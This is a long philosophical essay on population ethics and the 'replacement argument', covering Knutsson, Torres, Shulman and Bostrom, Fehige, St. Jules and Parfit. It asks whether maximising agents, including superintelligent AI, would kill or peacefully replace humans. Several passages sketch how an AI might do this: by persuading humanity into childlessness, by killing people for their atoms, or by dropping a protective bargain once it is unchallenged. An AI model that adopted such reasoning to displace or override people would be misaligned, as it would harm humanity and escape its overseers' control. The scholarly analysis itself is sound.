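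Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has the same problem. He cites Dale Jamieson, who described a "Replacement Argument" in 1984. According to this argument, a utilitarian has no objection to killing everyone painlessly if equally happy people, who would otherwise never have existed, replace them. The new people need not be happier, because traditional utilitarianism counts an act as right if no alternative would produce a larger sum. If replacing everyone would produce a larger sum than any alternative, it is the only right act on this view. Knutsson says that academic philosophers have barely mentioned the argument since, although they continue to cite the one against negative utilitarianism.

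He collects five cases of this kind.

| Case | What someone can do | Theory on which it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth | Negative |
| Paradise with Suffering | Painlessly kill everyone in a paradise that would still contain some suffering, perhaps mild and brief | Negative |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | Painlessly kill everyone when the future would otherwise contain more suffering than happiness | Traditional |
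| Suboptimal Earth | Kill everyone and replace them with new beings, such as brains in vats or sentient machines, for a larger total | Traditional |
| Suboptimal Paradise | Kill everyone in a paradise without suffering and replace them with beings who have more well-being in total | Traditional |

In both "Suboptimal" cases the gain may be very small, and in Suboptimal Paradise no one can excuse the killing by saying that the people who die were miserable. These cases also weaken the defence from large numbers. In an appendix that he cut from the published paper, Knutsson points out that one can describe such cases with ordinary levels of well-being and a modest number of beings, so the horror they provoke need not come from a failure to imagine billions of lives.

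Knutsson argues that these cases are at least as bad for traditional utilitarianism as Elimination is for negative utilitarianism, so nobody should give up the negative theory for the traditional one on this ground. He does not claim that they refute traditional utilitarianism. He examines three replies that utilitarians have given to smaller cases, such as the doctor with five patients, and asks whether any of them works better for the traditional theory than for the negative one.

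One reply is that killing everyone would not be so objectionable in the circumstances. A traditional utilitarian might add that their theory recommends it only in some situations, but so does the negative theory. Suppose life on Earth will contain 100 units of happiness and 60 of suffering, and someone can replace it with life that contains 300 and 200. The net sum rises from 40 to 100, so a traditional utilitarian would kill and replace everyone. A negative utilitarian would not, because suffering would rise from 60 to 200. (If killing everyone without replacing them were also possible, the negative utilitarian would choose that.)

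Each side can also describe the future in a way that supports its view. Tännsjö's twinkling sky makes replacement look like progress, and a negative utilitarian can point to torture, which may become much worse with better technology. Knutsson thinks the negative utilitarian has the better argument, because killing seems least objectionable when it prevents something worse. His examples include killing an injured animal to end its suffering and a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill. Creating happier beings does not seem to him a good enough reason to kill.

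This judgement is plausible, but his examples may not support the negative theory as much as he thinks. The animal is suffering and the gunman is a threat, whereas killing everyone would also kill contented people who threaten nobody. Knutsson also holds that experiences are never better than neutral, and says even his major accomplishments have mainly brought relief. Someone who believes happiness is a positive good will more easily regard its loss as a harm worth preventing.

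Another reply is that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice. Both kinds of utilitarian have strong reasons to cooperate with people who have other values. Negative utilitarians also have to consider that after human extinction, wild animals would go on suffering and a new civilisation might evolve. Traditional utilitarians have to consider that an AI designed to replace humans might fail and create vast suffering instead, so a careful and peaceful approach may well be best for them. But Knutsson notes that developing AI looks less suspicious than developing a weapon, so someone planning a replacement might be less likely to get caught. An AI with utilitarian goals might also kill humans because they were in its way or because it could use their atoms. He concludes that the two theories seem roughly equally likely to recommend killing everyone at some point, and that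 anyone who sees a difference should explain it.

The remaining reply is that utilitarians may do more good by adopting firm rules against killing, because people who calculate the consequences of every act often make mistakes. Knutsson answers that such rules affect how people should make decisions but not which acts are right. If killing everyone would produce the best result, it is still right under utilitarianism, even if a well-trained utilitarian would refuse. The best rules may also differ from person to person, and it might be best for at least one powerful leader to be willing to make an exception. If utilitarians should ever calculate, they should do so when the stakes are this high. Negative utilitarians can also appeal to rules against killing, so the reply gives neither side an advantage.

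### How utilitarians answered

When utilitarians and others discussed the paper online in 2019, some accepted its implications. One participant argued that we should not test moral theories by our intuitions about cases, since many intuitions exist only because they were useful to our ancestors. He added that mathematicians would make little progress if they judged proofs by how intuitive the results were. He thought utilitarianism followed from more basic claims, including that only experience matters and that it doesn't matter whose experience it is. Another participant said they would rather reject the intuitions than the framework.

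The argument relies heavily on the claim about identity. Another participant spelled out that claim by supposing that nobody remains the same individual from one moment to the next. If so, when someone dies in their sleep, the choice was between two new individuals, one of whom would be better off, rather than between that person and a replacement. Anyone who thinks that a person persists through the night can say that death deprives that person of something, although a total utilitarian would still have to accept that a large enough gain to others outweighs the loss.

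One critic called Suboptimal Earth a straw man, arguing that it confuses which world is better with what to do. A utilitarian deciding whether to kill everyone would have to estimate the chance that the better world would follow. If a superintelligent machine promised to turn the galaxy into a utopia in return for its freedom, a sensible utilitarian would be suspicious. That is good practical advice, but Knutsson's case stipulates that the better world does follow.

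A participant sympathetic to consequentialism, but not a utilitarian, said that utilitarians should commit in advance not to harm people with other values, because they would gain more from cooperation than from conflict. With billions of galaxies available, he argued, refusing to leave even one for existing beings would be absurdly overconfident. Knutsson replied by imagining a dictator who has made no such commitment and is powerful enough to ignore everyone else's wishes. The participant answered that even this dictator might be in a simulation that tests his behaviour, or might later meet aliens. If one rules out these possibilities, he said, everyone else has a reason to stop such a person from gaining power. A pure utilitarian cannot fully accept this last answer, because on their theory the dictator would be acting rightly.

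In another variant, almost all humans have become utilitarians and spread through the universe when someone invents happier beings who could replace them. According to utilitarianism, it would be right for them to replace themselves voluntarily. One participant found this far less repugnant because nobody would be imposing anything on anyone. If most people agree, much of what is wrong with Suboptimal Earth is the lack of consent, which the sum of well-being does not include.

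### What a ban on killing leaves open

If a moral theory forbids killing innocent people, nobody may carry out Suboptimal Earth or Suboptimal Paradise, however large the gain. But replacement does not require killing, because every human alive today will eventually die.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, imagines a superintelligent AI that persuades everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. A satisfaction maximiser that obeyed a strict rule against killing could still replace humanity this way, and would lose almost nothing by waiting. If the resources will last a billion years, leaving them to humans for 120 years gives up about one eight-millionth of that time.

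An AI could also make people infertile. A rule against killing does not cover this, but a right to control one's own body does, at least if the AI acts without consent. Torres cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who applies T.M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She holds that a principle permitting extinction is acceptable if it has no involuntary bad effects on the interests of living people. Secret sterilisation would fail this test, since many people want children, while honest persuasion would pass. The hard cases are in between. An AI might offer companions who are more agreeable than any spouse or child, or buy so much land and energy that few people could afford a family. Whether either violates anyone's rights depends on which rights people have besides the right to life.

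Opinions also differ on whether a peaceful ending would be bad. Torres distinguishes "equivalence views", on which human extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, from "further-loss views", on which the absence of humans is a loss in itself. On an equivalence view, extinction through freely chosen childlessness is not bad. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, however, thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable. But a total utilitarian would regret only the loss of future happiness, and happy successors would make up for that. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler points to a loss they might not make up for. Much of what people value, including jokes, songs and family celebrations, depends on human activity, and valuing something partly means wanting it to continue.

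Even a promise to prevent human extinction may not rule out replacement. Torres notes that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. Under Bostrom's definition, an AI could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. The rule against killing would forbid this mass murder, but replacing humans peacefully would break neither that rule nor the promise.

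If super-beneficiaries already exist, rights may even harm humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a basic income that supports people whose jobs AI has taken. Suppose a fund pays each of ten billion humans $20,000 a year. If 990 billion digital minds acquire an equal claim, everyone gets $200, which might support a digital mind but not a human. Sharing the money according to how much each recipient benefits would also favour digital minds, since the same sum might give a digital mind another year of life and a human another day. Digital minds could also use equal voting rights to outvote humans on taxes and property.

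This involves no direct killing, and it follows from principles that many non-utilitarians accept. Property rights would help humans who already own enough, because many theories forbid taking one person's possessions to benefit another. But they would not help people who live on wages if competition from digital minds drives wages below what a human needs to survive.

One option is to restrict how fast digital minds reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom respond to the concern that this would attack reproductive freedom by comparing it with a world in which humans could make a baby from garden waste every few minutes. Societies there would presumably limit births or require parents to show that they could support their children. If people could copy themselves, the law might make each person share one vote with all their copies. These rules would apply equally to humans and machines, so they would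 protect humans without treating them as superior. Another option is to avoid creating super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom mention the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who opposes creating "posthumans" partly because their claims would override ours.

### A ten-thousandth for humans

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise, which they explain by comparing three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, and policy B gives all of them to super-beneficiaries. Policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B, because well-being rises roughly in proportion to the resources that super-beneficiaries receive. For ordinary humans, C might be at least 90% as good as A, because digital minds could make the world enormously richer and people benefit less and less from extra wealth. If the economy grew to a million times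 its present size, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times everything humans have now.

The compromise is attractive before anyone knows who will be in control. Suppose that without it, a total utilitarian has a chance p of getting B, and humans get A if the utilitarian loses. If the utilitarian values B at 100 and A at approximately 0, the gamble is worth 100p and the compromise 99.99, so the utilitarian should accept the compromise unless p is above 99.99%. The compromise is worth 90 to humans on the equivalent scale, so they should accept it unless their own chance of winning is above 90%. Both sides therefore do better by agreeing whenever p is between 10% and 99.99%.

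Someone unsure which moral theory is correct has a similar reason to choose C. Shulman and Bostrom admit that this depends on how one handles the uncertainty. If the value at stake under each theory is multiplied by the probability that the theory is true, the enormous utilitarian totals may outweigh everything else, and all the resources would go to super-beneficiaries even if one thought the utilitarian theory was probably false. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible to set something aside for humans.

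A strict maximiser that already had control would refuse, because it would be certain of getting B, and 100 is more than 99.99. The difference is only 0.01%, but Torres cites an estimate that the universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ digital people, and 0.01% of that is 10⁵⁴. From the maximiser's point of view, keeping humanity alive would be a net loss of almost that many good lives, since the humans would add comparatively little well-being of their own. It might keep an earlier bargain if breaking it had bad consequences, but once it had nothing to fear or gain from anyone, its goal would give it no reason to do so.

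Shulman and Bostrom accept that such an arrangement is harder to sustain than to describe. One method they suggest is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it and would design later generations to want the same. They compare this to how societies protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. Some people would object to engineering minds to consent to a privilege for humans, as they would object to parents altering their children's genes to make them obedient. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a child would have developed some character without the interference, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. They also think a digital mind, unlike the child, might have no suppressed desires that conflict with the ones its makers chose.

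## The view that creating satisfied desires is no gain

An agent can satisfy a desire that someone already has, or it can create a new desire that is easy to satisfy and then satisfy it. Either way the world contains one more satisfied desire, so the argument for replacement treats the two as equally good. Some philosophers deny that the second is any gain. If they are right, and if satisfaction means satisfied desires rather than pleasure, an agent has no reason to fill the universe with easily satisfied minds.

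### Only frustration counts

The philosopher Christoph Fehige (1998) argues in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, other things being equal. He calls this doctrine antifrustrationism. Suppose we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman called Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. Once Kate has the wish, painting the tree helps her, because a green tree would frustrate her. But on his view, the pill and the paint together leave her no better off than before.

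Parfit had described a similar case in 1984. Someone injects you with a drag that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. You will always have plenty of the drug, and taking it is neither pleasant nor painful. You will always regret becoming an addict, but this regret is much weaker than the desire you satisfy each morning. A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that the injection improves your life, which few people would believe.

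Antifrustrationism avoids this result but has a drastic consequence, which Fehige accepts. On this view, a satisfied desire is exactly as good as no desire, and a frustrated desire is worse than either. Every human life contains some frustrated desires, so if only desires matter, it would have been better for each of us never to have existed, and even a life in which every wish came true would only be as good as no life.

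An antifrustrationist agent would therefore have no reason to make easily satisfied minds, but it might have a reason to get rid of humans. Suppose that killing a woman would frustrate 70 units of desire, and letting her live would frustrate 100 units over the rest of her life. The agent would do better by killing her. If a rule against killing prevented this, the agent would still want nobody to have children. It would also prefer easily satisfied successors to human ones, because minds whose desires are all satisfied add no frustration.

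### Singer's debts

The utilitarian Peter Singer compared preferences with debts. In this model, creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying it cancels the debit. Paying a debt is good, but nobody gets richer by borrowing money to pay it back. Singer did not accept the whole model, because it implies that voluntary human extinction would be a good outcome. He discussed possible preferences in the same symposium as Fehige, in *Preferences* (1998), which Fehige edited with Ulla Wessels.

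Singer had come to the subject through the killing of animals. On the total view, a happy animal can be replaced without loss by an equally happy one, as people can in Jamieson's Replacement Argument. Singer contrasted this with a *prior-existence view*, which counts only beings who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide. On that view, an animal's lost future counts against killing it, and breeding another happy animal does not make up for the loss.

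The prior-existence view has trouble accounting for miserable lives. Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive will suffer badly and die young. On this view, the child's suffering does not count in their decision, because the child will exist only if they conceive it. Nearly everyone thinks that it should count. But if a miserable life is a reason against having a child, one needs to explain why a happy life is not a reason in favour. The debt model can explain this because it counts only frustration, but it then gives a reason against having any child at all.

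Another difficulty is what it means for a new life to be neutral. Suppose that having a child with a decent life leaves the world as good as having no child, and that the same is true of a child with a wonderful life. The two worlds with children are then equally good, although the one with the wonderful life is surely better. A defender can reply that "neutral" means the world with a child is not comparable with the world without one, rather than equally good. That removes the contradiction, but an agent can then no longer count new lives as zeros when it adds up value.

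### Which desires to count

Person-affecting views hold that we can benefit people but have no reason to create happy people for their own sake. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson summed them up as being "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". A common argument for them is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Someone who never exists cannot be worse off, so creating a happy person doesn't seem to be better for that person than not creating them.

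Ingmar Persson rejects the last step of this argument. He holds that people who never exist are merely possible beings, for whom not existing is worse than a good life would be. Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's merely possible persons*, reply that his argument is invalid as stated and that a repaired version needs very doubtful premises. This does not support Narveson's slogan, though. They also think we can make sense of duties about having children without giving merely possible people any moral standing. A total utilitarian can similarly say that a world with more happy people is better without being better for anyone.

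In 1989 Brian Barry adapted the slogan to desires. He was in favour of making desires satisfied but neutral about making satisfied desires. Such a view is *preference-affecting*. It is also person-affecting, since a new person's desires are all new, but it applies too when someone gives an existing person new desires.

Versions of the view differ over which desires count, as an example shows. An agent controls land with an orchard on it and can keep the orchard, replace it with a house, or clear the land for computers running 100 new minds. Mara, who is alive now, wants the house, with a strength of 10. Leo, who will be born next year whatever the agent does, will want the orchard to stay, with a strength of 30. Each new mind would want to exist, with a strength of 1. A satisfied desire scores its strength, and a frustrated one scores minus its strength.

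| Desires that count | House | Orchard | Computers | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All desires in each outcome (total view) | −20 | 20 | 60 | Computers |
| Frustrated desires only (antifrustrationism) | −30 | −10 | −40 | Orchard |
| Desires that exist now (presentism) | 10 | −10 | −10 | House |
| Desires that will exist whatever the agent does (necessitarianism) | −20 | 20 | −40 | Orchard |
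| Desires in the actual outcome (actualism), if the agent does not build the computers | −20 | 20 | −40 | Orchard |
| Desires in the actual outcome (actualism), if it does build them | −120 | −80 | 60 | Computers |

Only the total view always favours replacing the orchard with computers. Under actualism, the best option depends on what the agent does. Once the new minds exist, their wish to exist counts, even in assessing options where they would never have existed. This lowers the scores of the house and the orchard by 100, so an agent that has built the computers can truthfully say that it chose the best option.

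### Arneson's pill

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined being married to Sam, devoted to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would instantly replace these desires with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. Michael St. Jules, who has written a series of essays on preference-affecting views for the EA Forum, changes the example to make the new life more respectable. In his version, the pill would leave Arneson wanting only to learn about the world. He would abandon Sam, his friends and his career, and live modestly so that he could spend most of his time happily reading about science.

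St. Jules stipulates that Arneson would have a happy and fulfilling life without the pill, but an even better one with it, on every general measure of how satisfied he is. Unlike Nozick's experience machine, the pill would not deceive him. If more satisfaction over a lifetime is always better for a person, Arneson should take the pill.

Rawls objected that theories of this kind treat us as "bare persons", ready to give up any loyalty for more satisfaction. St. Jules grants that Arneson might choose to be like that. If he cares more about being satisfied than about Sam and the rest, taking the pill fits what he already wants. But if he would rather keep his attachments, St. Jules thinks the pill would be worse for him, however much he enjoyed the reading.

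Using the pill to replace a person's desires is similar to the maximiser replacing people. Both remove existing desires and make up for the loss by creating others that are easier to satisfy. St. Jules regards killing and replacing a person as a more extreme case of the same thing, in which nothing of the person's identity survives.

Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* describes an extreme case, a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes her want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she passionately wants it to be even. Everyone plugged into the machine is maximally satisfied, and creating more people to plug in would raise the total satisfaction further. Wanting to keep her present desires does not protect her, because the machine can remove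 that wish first.

One reply in favour of the pill is that people often misjudge what is good for them. Tomasik would weigh a person's present wish for unprotected sex against the wish of his future selves not to live with AIDS. Arneson may be unfair to his future self in the same way if he refuses the pill. St. Jules answers that the person who risks AIDS will want to be healthy whether or not he has unprotected sex, but Arneson will crave science articles only if he takes the pill, so refusing it frustrates no later desire.

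Others might agree that the pill would be better for Arneson but say that nobody may force it on him. St. Jules finds this rule strange if it only prevents us from doing what is best for Arneson. A rule about what I may do also gives me no reason to stop somebody else from drugging him. A utilitarian could add that ignoring people's consent usually turns out badly and destroys trust. St. Jules thinks these are good practical reasons, but they do not explain why the pill would be bad for Arneson even if everything went as promised.

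Perhaps Arneson's two lives are too different to compare. Arneson wrote that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. But if that is right, we would apparently have no reason to prevent the accident.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested that the more someone manipulates his values, the less the future person is him. Another reader concluded that the pill harms one person to benefit another, which is an ordinary utilitarian trade-off, not a new problem. St. Jules replied that people do not become someone else when they fall in or out of love. A pill could change Arneson's most important desire and leave his memories, intelligence and personality as they were.

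That reader also pressed St. Jules on the "Platinum Rule", which requires us to treat others as they would have us treat them, and asked at what time their wishes should count. If only their wishes at the moment of decision count, we must ignore changes of mind that we know are coming. If we go by the wishes they would have over their lives if we did nothing, we should not warn a man who is about to swallow the pill because he thinks it is a sweet, since without a warning he will soon be glad he took it. St. Jules admitted that he was not fully convinced by the rule and was trying to express something close to it. Necessitarianism gives a better answer. We should warn the man, because his attachment to his family exists whether or not we do, while his enthusiasm for science would exist only if we said nothing.

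St. Jules takes such a strange case seriously because people may one day be able to reprogram conscious artificial minds. Humans could be at risk too. Hibbard later admitted that the AI he proposed would have modified humans to be easier to satisfy.

### When new desires seem welcome

A preference-affecting view also has to account for cases where acquiring a new desire seems good. Introducing a friend to a hobby that she will come to love looks like a favour, and someone who cares about almost nothing seems to lack something. Chappell gives the example of helping children develop new interests. St. Jules replies that children usually discover what they were already disposed to enjoy, and he counts such dispositions among the attitudes that matter. New interests also help children make friends and avoid boredom, which they will want anyway. This reply is plausible, but it relies heavily on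 the distinction between revealing a desire and creating one. If Arneson already mildly liked science, it would be hard to say whether the pill revealed a desire or created one.

Zinke describes cases in which changing people's desires seems right. A teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, and singing lessons will not help, so her parents should try to interest her in painting or sport. A couple can afford one honeymoon, but one of them wants the sea and the other the mountains. She considers the principle that we should satisfy the preferences people have if we can, and change them only if we cannot. This permits encouraging the teenager to paint but not using the preference adjustment machine. She objects that a preference utilitarian cannot justify the principle, because it seems to rest on the value of autonomy or personal identity, and preference utilitarianism values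 only satisfaction.

Her objection works against anyone who wants to maximise satisfaction. Defenders of a preference-affecting view don't have that aim, but they still need a reason to give priority to the desires people already have. Tomasik describes an intuition that might provide one. He says that in a universe of stars and lifeless planets, nothing seems to matter, because nobody is there to care. If we add a single being, Chris, who cares only about building domino towers, then building them becomes good in some sense. If value enters the world with those who care about things, Chris's existence gives us a reason to help him with his towers, but the empty universe contained no reason to create him. However, Tomasik uses the example to support preference utilitarianism in general, and someone who shares the intuition could still think that the universe improved when Chris arrived and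 got his towers.

### People who do not exist yet

Under presentism, Mara's house should be built because Leo does not exist yet and so does not count. The view would also permit burying poison that would leak in two hundred years, unless people alive today minded. Few people find that acceptable, and St. Jules rejects presentism.

Necessitarianism counts Leo, but over longer periods there are few people like him. A large change in policy affects who meets whom and when they conceive children, so after two centuries there may be nobody alive who would have existed anyway. Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. Suppose exhausting the soil would make everyone alive today slightly better off, and the people living in two hundred years would have a well-being of 40. If we conserved the soil, different people would live then, with a well-being of 80. Exhausting the soil would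 not harm the people with a well-being of 40, since their lives are worth living and they would not otherwise have existed. Necessitarianism therefore favours exhausting it. Most people think that would be wrong, and many philosophers follow Parfit in rejecting the person-affecting principle for this reason.

One response is to count the frustrations of everyone who will ever live, but not to count their satisfactions as a reason to create them. On this view, we have a reason to conserve soil if exhausting it would leave people hungrier and more disappointed with their lives. But it is hard to hold this view without accepting Fehige's conclusion that it would be better if nobody came after us. St. Jules, who is fairly sympathetic to the view that having children is wrong, mentions work by Theron Pummer that resolves some of these cases by comparing how much future people would have to regret,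 without condemning all procreation.

These problems affect how much the view protects humans. Suppose an AI persuades everyone to stop having children, as in the peaceful extinction that Torres imagines, and plans to create easily satisfied minds afterwards. A necessitarian view doesn't count these successors' satisfaction as a gain, but it also doesn't count it as a loss that future humans are never born. St. Jules expects preference-affecting views to give less priority to preventing extinction for this reason. The view still counts the desires of people who exist anyway. Many of them want humanity, or at least their own families and traditions, to continue, and an agent that respected their desires would have to take this into account. It could not avoid this by drugging them to stop caring. But if people lost interest in the future of their own accord, the view would give no reason to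 bring future humans into existence.

The view also stops protecting humans once the new minds exist. If someone else has already created a billion of them, their desires exist whatever we do, so we have to count them. Suppose the computers in the example are already running, and Mara and Leo could have the land only if the agent switched the computers off. Even on a necessitarian view, keeping the computers would then score 60 and restoring the orchard −80. An agent that follows the view may therefore have to serve such minds if a less scrupulous agent has created them, even though it has no reason to create them itself.

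Actualism blocks the easiest route to satisfaction, but it does not reliably rule out creating easily satisfied minds. If the 100 new minds wanted only that there be at least fourteen stars, their wish would come true with or without the computers. Counting it would add 100 to every option, and the orchard would still win, with 120 to the computers' 60. The orchard loses only because the minds want to exist, and a designer who wanted an excuse to create them could give them that wish. St. Jules favours actualist views of some kind but concedes that some versions permit replacement. If Bob dies and Sally takes his place, and Sally gains more than Bob loses, each outcome is best according to the people who exist in it, so such a view permits either.

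### A higher bar

Someone might think that creating a good life achieves something, but less than helping someone who already exists. A hybrid view gives weight both to total satisfaction and to the desires people already have. St. Jules describes views of this kind, on which replacing a person's attachments, or a whole population, can still be for the best, but only if the gain is large enough. Chappell likes this approach and suggests that a change of values benefits someone only if the gain in well-being outweighs the person's loss of identity.

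A simple hybrid would multiply the satisfaction of created desires by some fraction k. With n new minds in the example, the computers score kn − 40 and the orchard scores 20, so the agent builds the computers if

n > 60 / k

On the total view, k is 1 and 61 minds are enough. The agent needs 241 if k is a quarter and 60,001 if k is a thousandth. Even 60,001 may not be difficult to run if each mind takes little energy. For any k above zero, some number of new minds is large enough, and the replacement argument concerns an agent that can make enormous numbers of them.

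A cap would work better than a discount. If all created satisfaction could never count for more than 50, the computers could score at most 10, and no number of new minds would displace the orchard. But once the cap was reached, another billion happy lives would add nothing, and it is hard to justify a limit of 50 rather than 500. St. Jules rejects hybrid views because he thinks they still impose too much on others, when we should "just listen" to what others care about.

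## The view that it matters what kinds of minds exist

A hybrid view gives extra weight to the desires people already have, but it still values new minds only by how satisfied they are. Another response to the replacement argument is that a population's value depends on more than well-being. On this view, a world of humans could be better than a world of easily satisfied minds with more well-being, because of what the humans love, know and make.

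### Losing the best things in life

The philosopher G.E. Moore held a view of this kind, now known as ideal utilitarianism. He agreed with other utilitarians that the right act is the one with the best results, but in *Principia Ethica* (1903) he denied that pleasure is the only good. He thought the most valuable things we know of are the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. Philosophers still disagree about whether happiness, liberty and friendship are distinct values or reduce to one "super value" (*Value Pluralism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

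Moore also held that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. Pleasure by itself may be worth little, and so may a beautiful object that nobody sees, but someone's enjoyment of that object may be worth a great deal. This is a reason to prefer a mind that appreciates things to one that only feels pleasure. It does not rule out replacing humans, though, because an ideal utilitarian still maximises value, and would prefer digital minds if they could enjoy beauty and company with fewer resources than humans need.

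Another approach is to deny that enough of a lesser good always outweighs a greater one, as Mill did for pleasures. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit imagines choosing between two futures for himself: a Century of Ecstasy, or a Drab Eternity with nothing bad in it and nothing good except muzak and potatoes. Like the oyster's long life, the eternity would be better if values simply added up, but Parfit thinks no number of drab days could be as good as the century.

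Parfit called the corresponding view about populations perfectionism. In the mere addition paradox, each change in which the best-off people lose a little and worse-off people gain much more seems an improvement. Parfit imagines that the world loses Mozart's music in one of these steps, Haydn's in the next, and then Venice and Verona. A perfectionist can reject the step that loses Mozart, even though it brings a large net benefit to the people affected. The perfectionist has to object early in the series, because near the end the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*, and nobody could plausibly refuse great benefits to the worst off to save that.

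Perfectionism is a stronger objection to replacing humans than to the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit grants that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be less repugnant if each person had one of the best experiences once in their life. Great music could survive this way among humans but not among mice. Perfectionism also offers a reason to regret human extinction that does not depend on counting lives. The most obvious reason, that extinction would prevent so many enjoyable and meaningful lives, appears to imply the Repugnant Conclusion, as Rendall points out.

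Parfit himself had doubts about perfectionism. He thought that preventing great suffering could not always matter less than preserving great art. He also thought that music ranges in small steps from Mozart to muzak, which makes it hard to explain why the best should outweigh any amount of what is nearly as good. He wrote that perfectionism seemed to him "at times, crazy", but he did not see how else to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

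Thirty years later, Parfit's *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016) answered the objection about small steps by arguing that many comparisons of value are imprecise. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse for you than being a doctor, and being a doctor might be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer. But being the less successful writer is still worse than being the more successful one, so "no worse than" does not carry over from one comparison to the next. If each world in a series has more people than the one before, with slightly lower quality of life, some steps may make things neither better nor worse. The final world can then be much worse than the first without a sudden drop in value anywhere.

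Parfit also changed who lives in the drab world. If its inhabitants were like us, some would compose long poems in their heads and others would be miserable, so their lives would not all contain nothing bad and little good. He therefore supposes that they are "psychologically much simpler than us". They resemble the simple minds a satisfaction maximiser might make, and on his view no number of them would be better than enough people with a high quality of life. However, this compares a world of flourishing people to a world of simple minds, so it does not settle whether an agent that kept a million flourishing humans could turn the rest of the galaxy into hedonium.

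### A test for new minds

The LessWrong post *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* proposed in 2013 that population ethics should consider which creatures exist as well as how well off they are. In the comments, the writer argued that creating a creature is good only if it has humane values, meaning complex values like those of humans, and will live a good life without excessively harming others.

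There are exceptions when others benefit enough. Someone may create a pet for company, or a person who will have a bad life but invent a vaccine. Simple minds are also better than nothing if all the minds with humane values are about to die out.

The writer holds that once a creature exists, its welfare counts along with everyone else's. A commenter had objected that if the happiness of simple life has any positive value, we end up having to create vast numbers of happy viruses, and if it has none, torturing a cat is acceptable. The writer replied that we have no reason to create cats for their own sake, but that every cat that exists matters. The writer also denied that viruses can be happy.

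The proposal implies that adding lives worth living can make the world worse. In the earlier post, the writer argued that most people already believe this. Many have fewer children than they could because they couldn't care for more, even though neglected children might still have worthwhile lives. This is weak evidence, because the parents may just think it is wrong to neglect a child.

### Humans at 50, animals at 100

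The writer then noticed that three of these judgements seemed to form a circle.

1. Humans with a total welfare of 50 are better than happy animals with a total of 100.
2. Humans at 50 together with suffering animals at −75 are worse than nothing.
3. Happy animals at 100 together with suffering animals at −75 are better than nothing, if creating humans is not an option.

Take the animals in the third judgement and replace the happy ones with humans. By the first judgement this is an improvement, and the suffering animals are no worse off. But the result is the population in the second judgement. Writing > for "better than", we get

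(humans 50, animals −75) > (animals 100, animals −75) > nothing > (humans 50, animals −75)

The writer's first solution was a rule that a population with a negative total can never be better than one with a positive total. The humans and suffering animals total −25, and the two groups of animals total 25, so replacing the happy animals with humans no longer counts as an improvement and the improvements no longer form a circle.

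The writer saw that the rule has a strange consequence. Suppose the humans and the suffering animals already exist, and the humans cannot help the animals. Creating happy animals with a total welfare of more than 25 would make the overall total positive, so the humans might have a duty to create them, even though this would not help any of the suffering animals.

The rule also makes the choice between humans and happy animals depend on the amount of suffering, even when both options contain the same amount.

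| Suffering in both populations | Total with humans (50) | Total with happy animals (100) | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | Humans |
| −49 | 1 | 51 | Humans |
| −51 | −1 | 49 | Happy animals |
| −75 | −25 | 25 | Happy animals |
| −120 | −70 | −20 | Humans |

In the last row both totals are negative, so the rule does not apply and the original preference for humans returns.

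The writer considered other solutions, such as ignoring populations that cannot affect each other, or letting some reasons override others as in rock-paper-scissors, but found none satisfying. In a later update, the writer concluded that this dissatisfaction came from confusing never creating the humans with killing or harming existing humans to make more happy animals. The writer would rather create a person with a lifetime welfare of 100 than one with 95, but would not kill the second person to replace them with the first.

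This explains why it seemed wrong to prefer the happy animals but does not remove the circle. All three judgements concern populations that nobody has created yet, so an objection to killing does not apply to them. The writer still needs the rule about negative totals, or a better one.

### A trillion mice and a distant galaxy

One commenter objected to giving humans absolute priority. Suppose one human life and a trillion happy mouse lives each have a well-being of 1. If humane values always come first, creating the one human is better than creating all the mice. The commenter thought it wrong to choose the human in such a case. A limited priority would avoid this result, but then enough mice could outweigh any number of humans.

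Another commenter defended limited weights with an example about steel. Suppose a one-gram paperclip is worth 1 and a one-tonne sculpture is worth a billion. A tonne of steel makes a million paperclips, so the sculpture is worth a thousand times as much as the paperclips. An opponent replied that this works only if one takes resource use into account when choosing the weights. Simple life might also use resources that humans do not need, in which case the two would not compete.

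The critic who raised the case of the mice also pointed out that the rule about negative totals makes decisions depend on beings they do not affect. Suppose someone can create a human with a well-being of 1, but only along with animals whose suffering comes to −50. If happy animals with a total of 100 live in a distant cluster of galaxies, the overall total is

100 + 1 − 50 = 51

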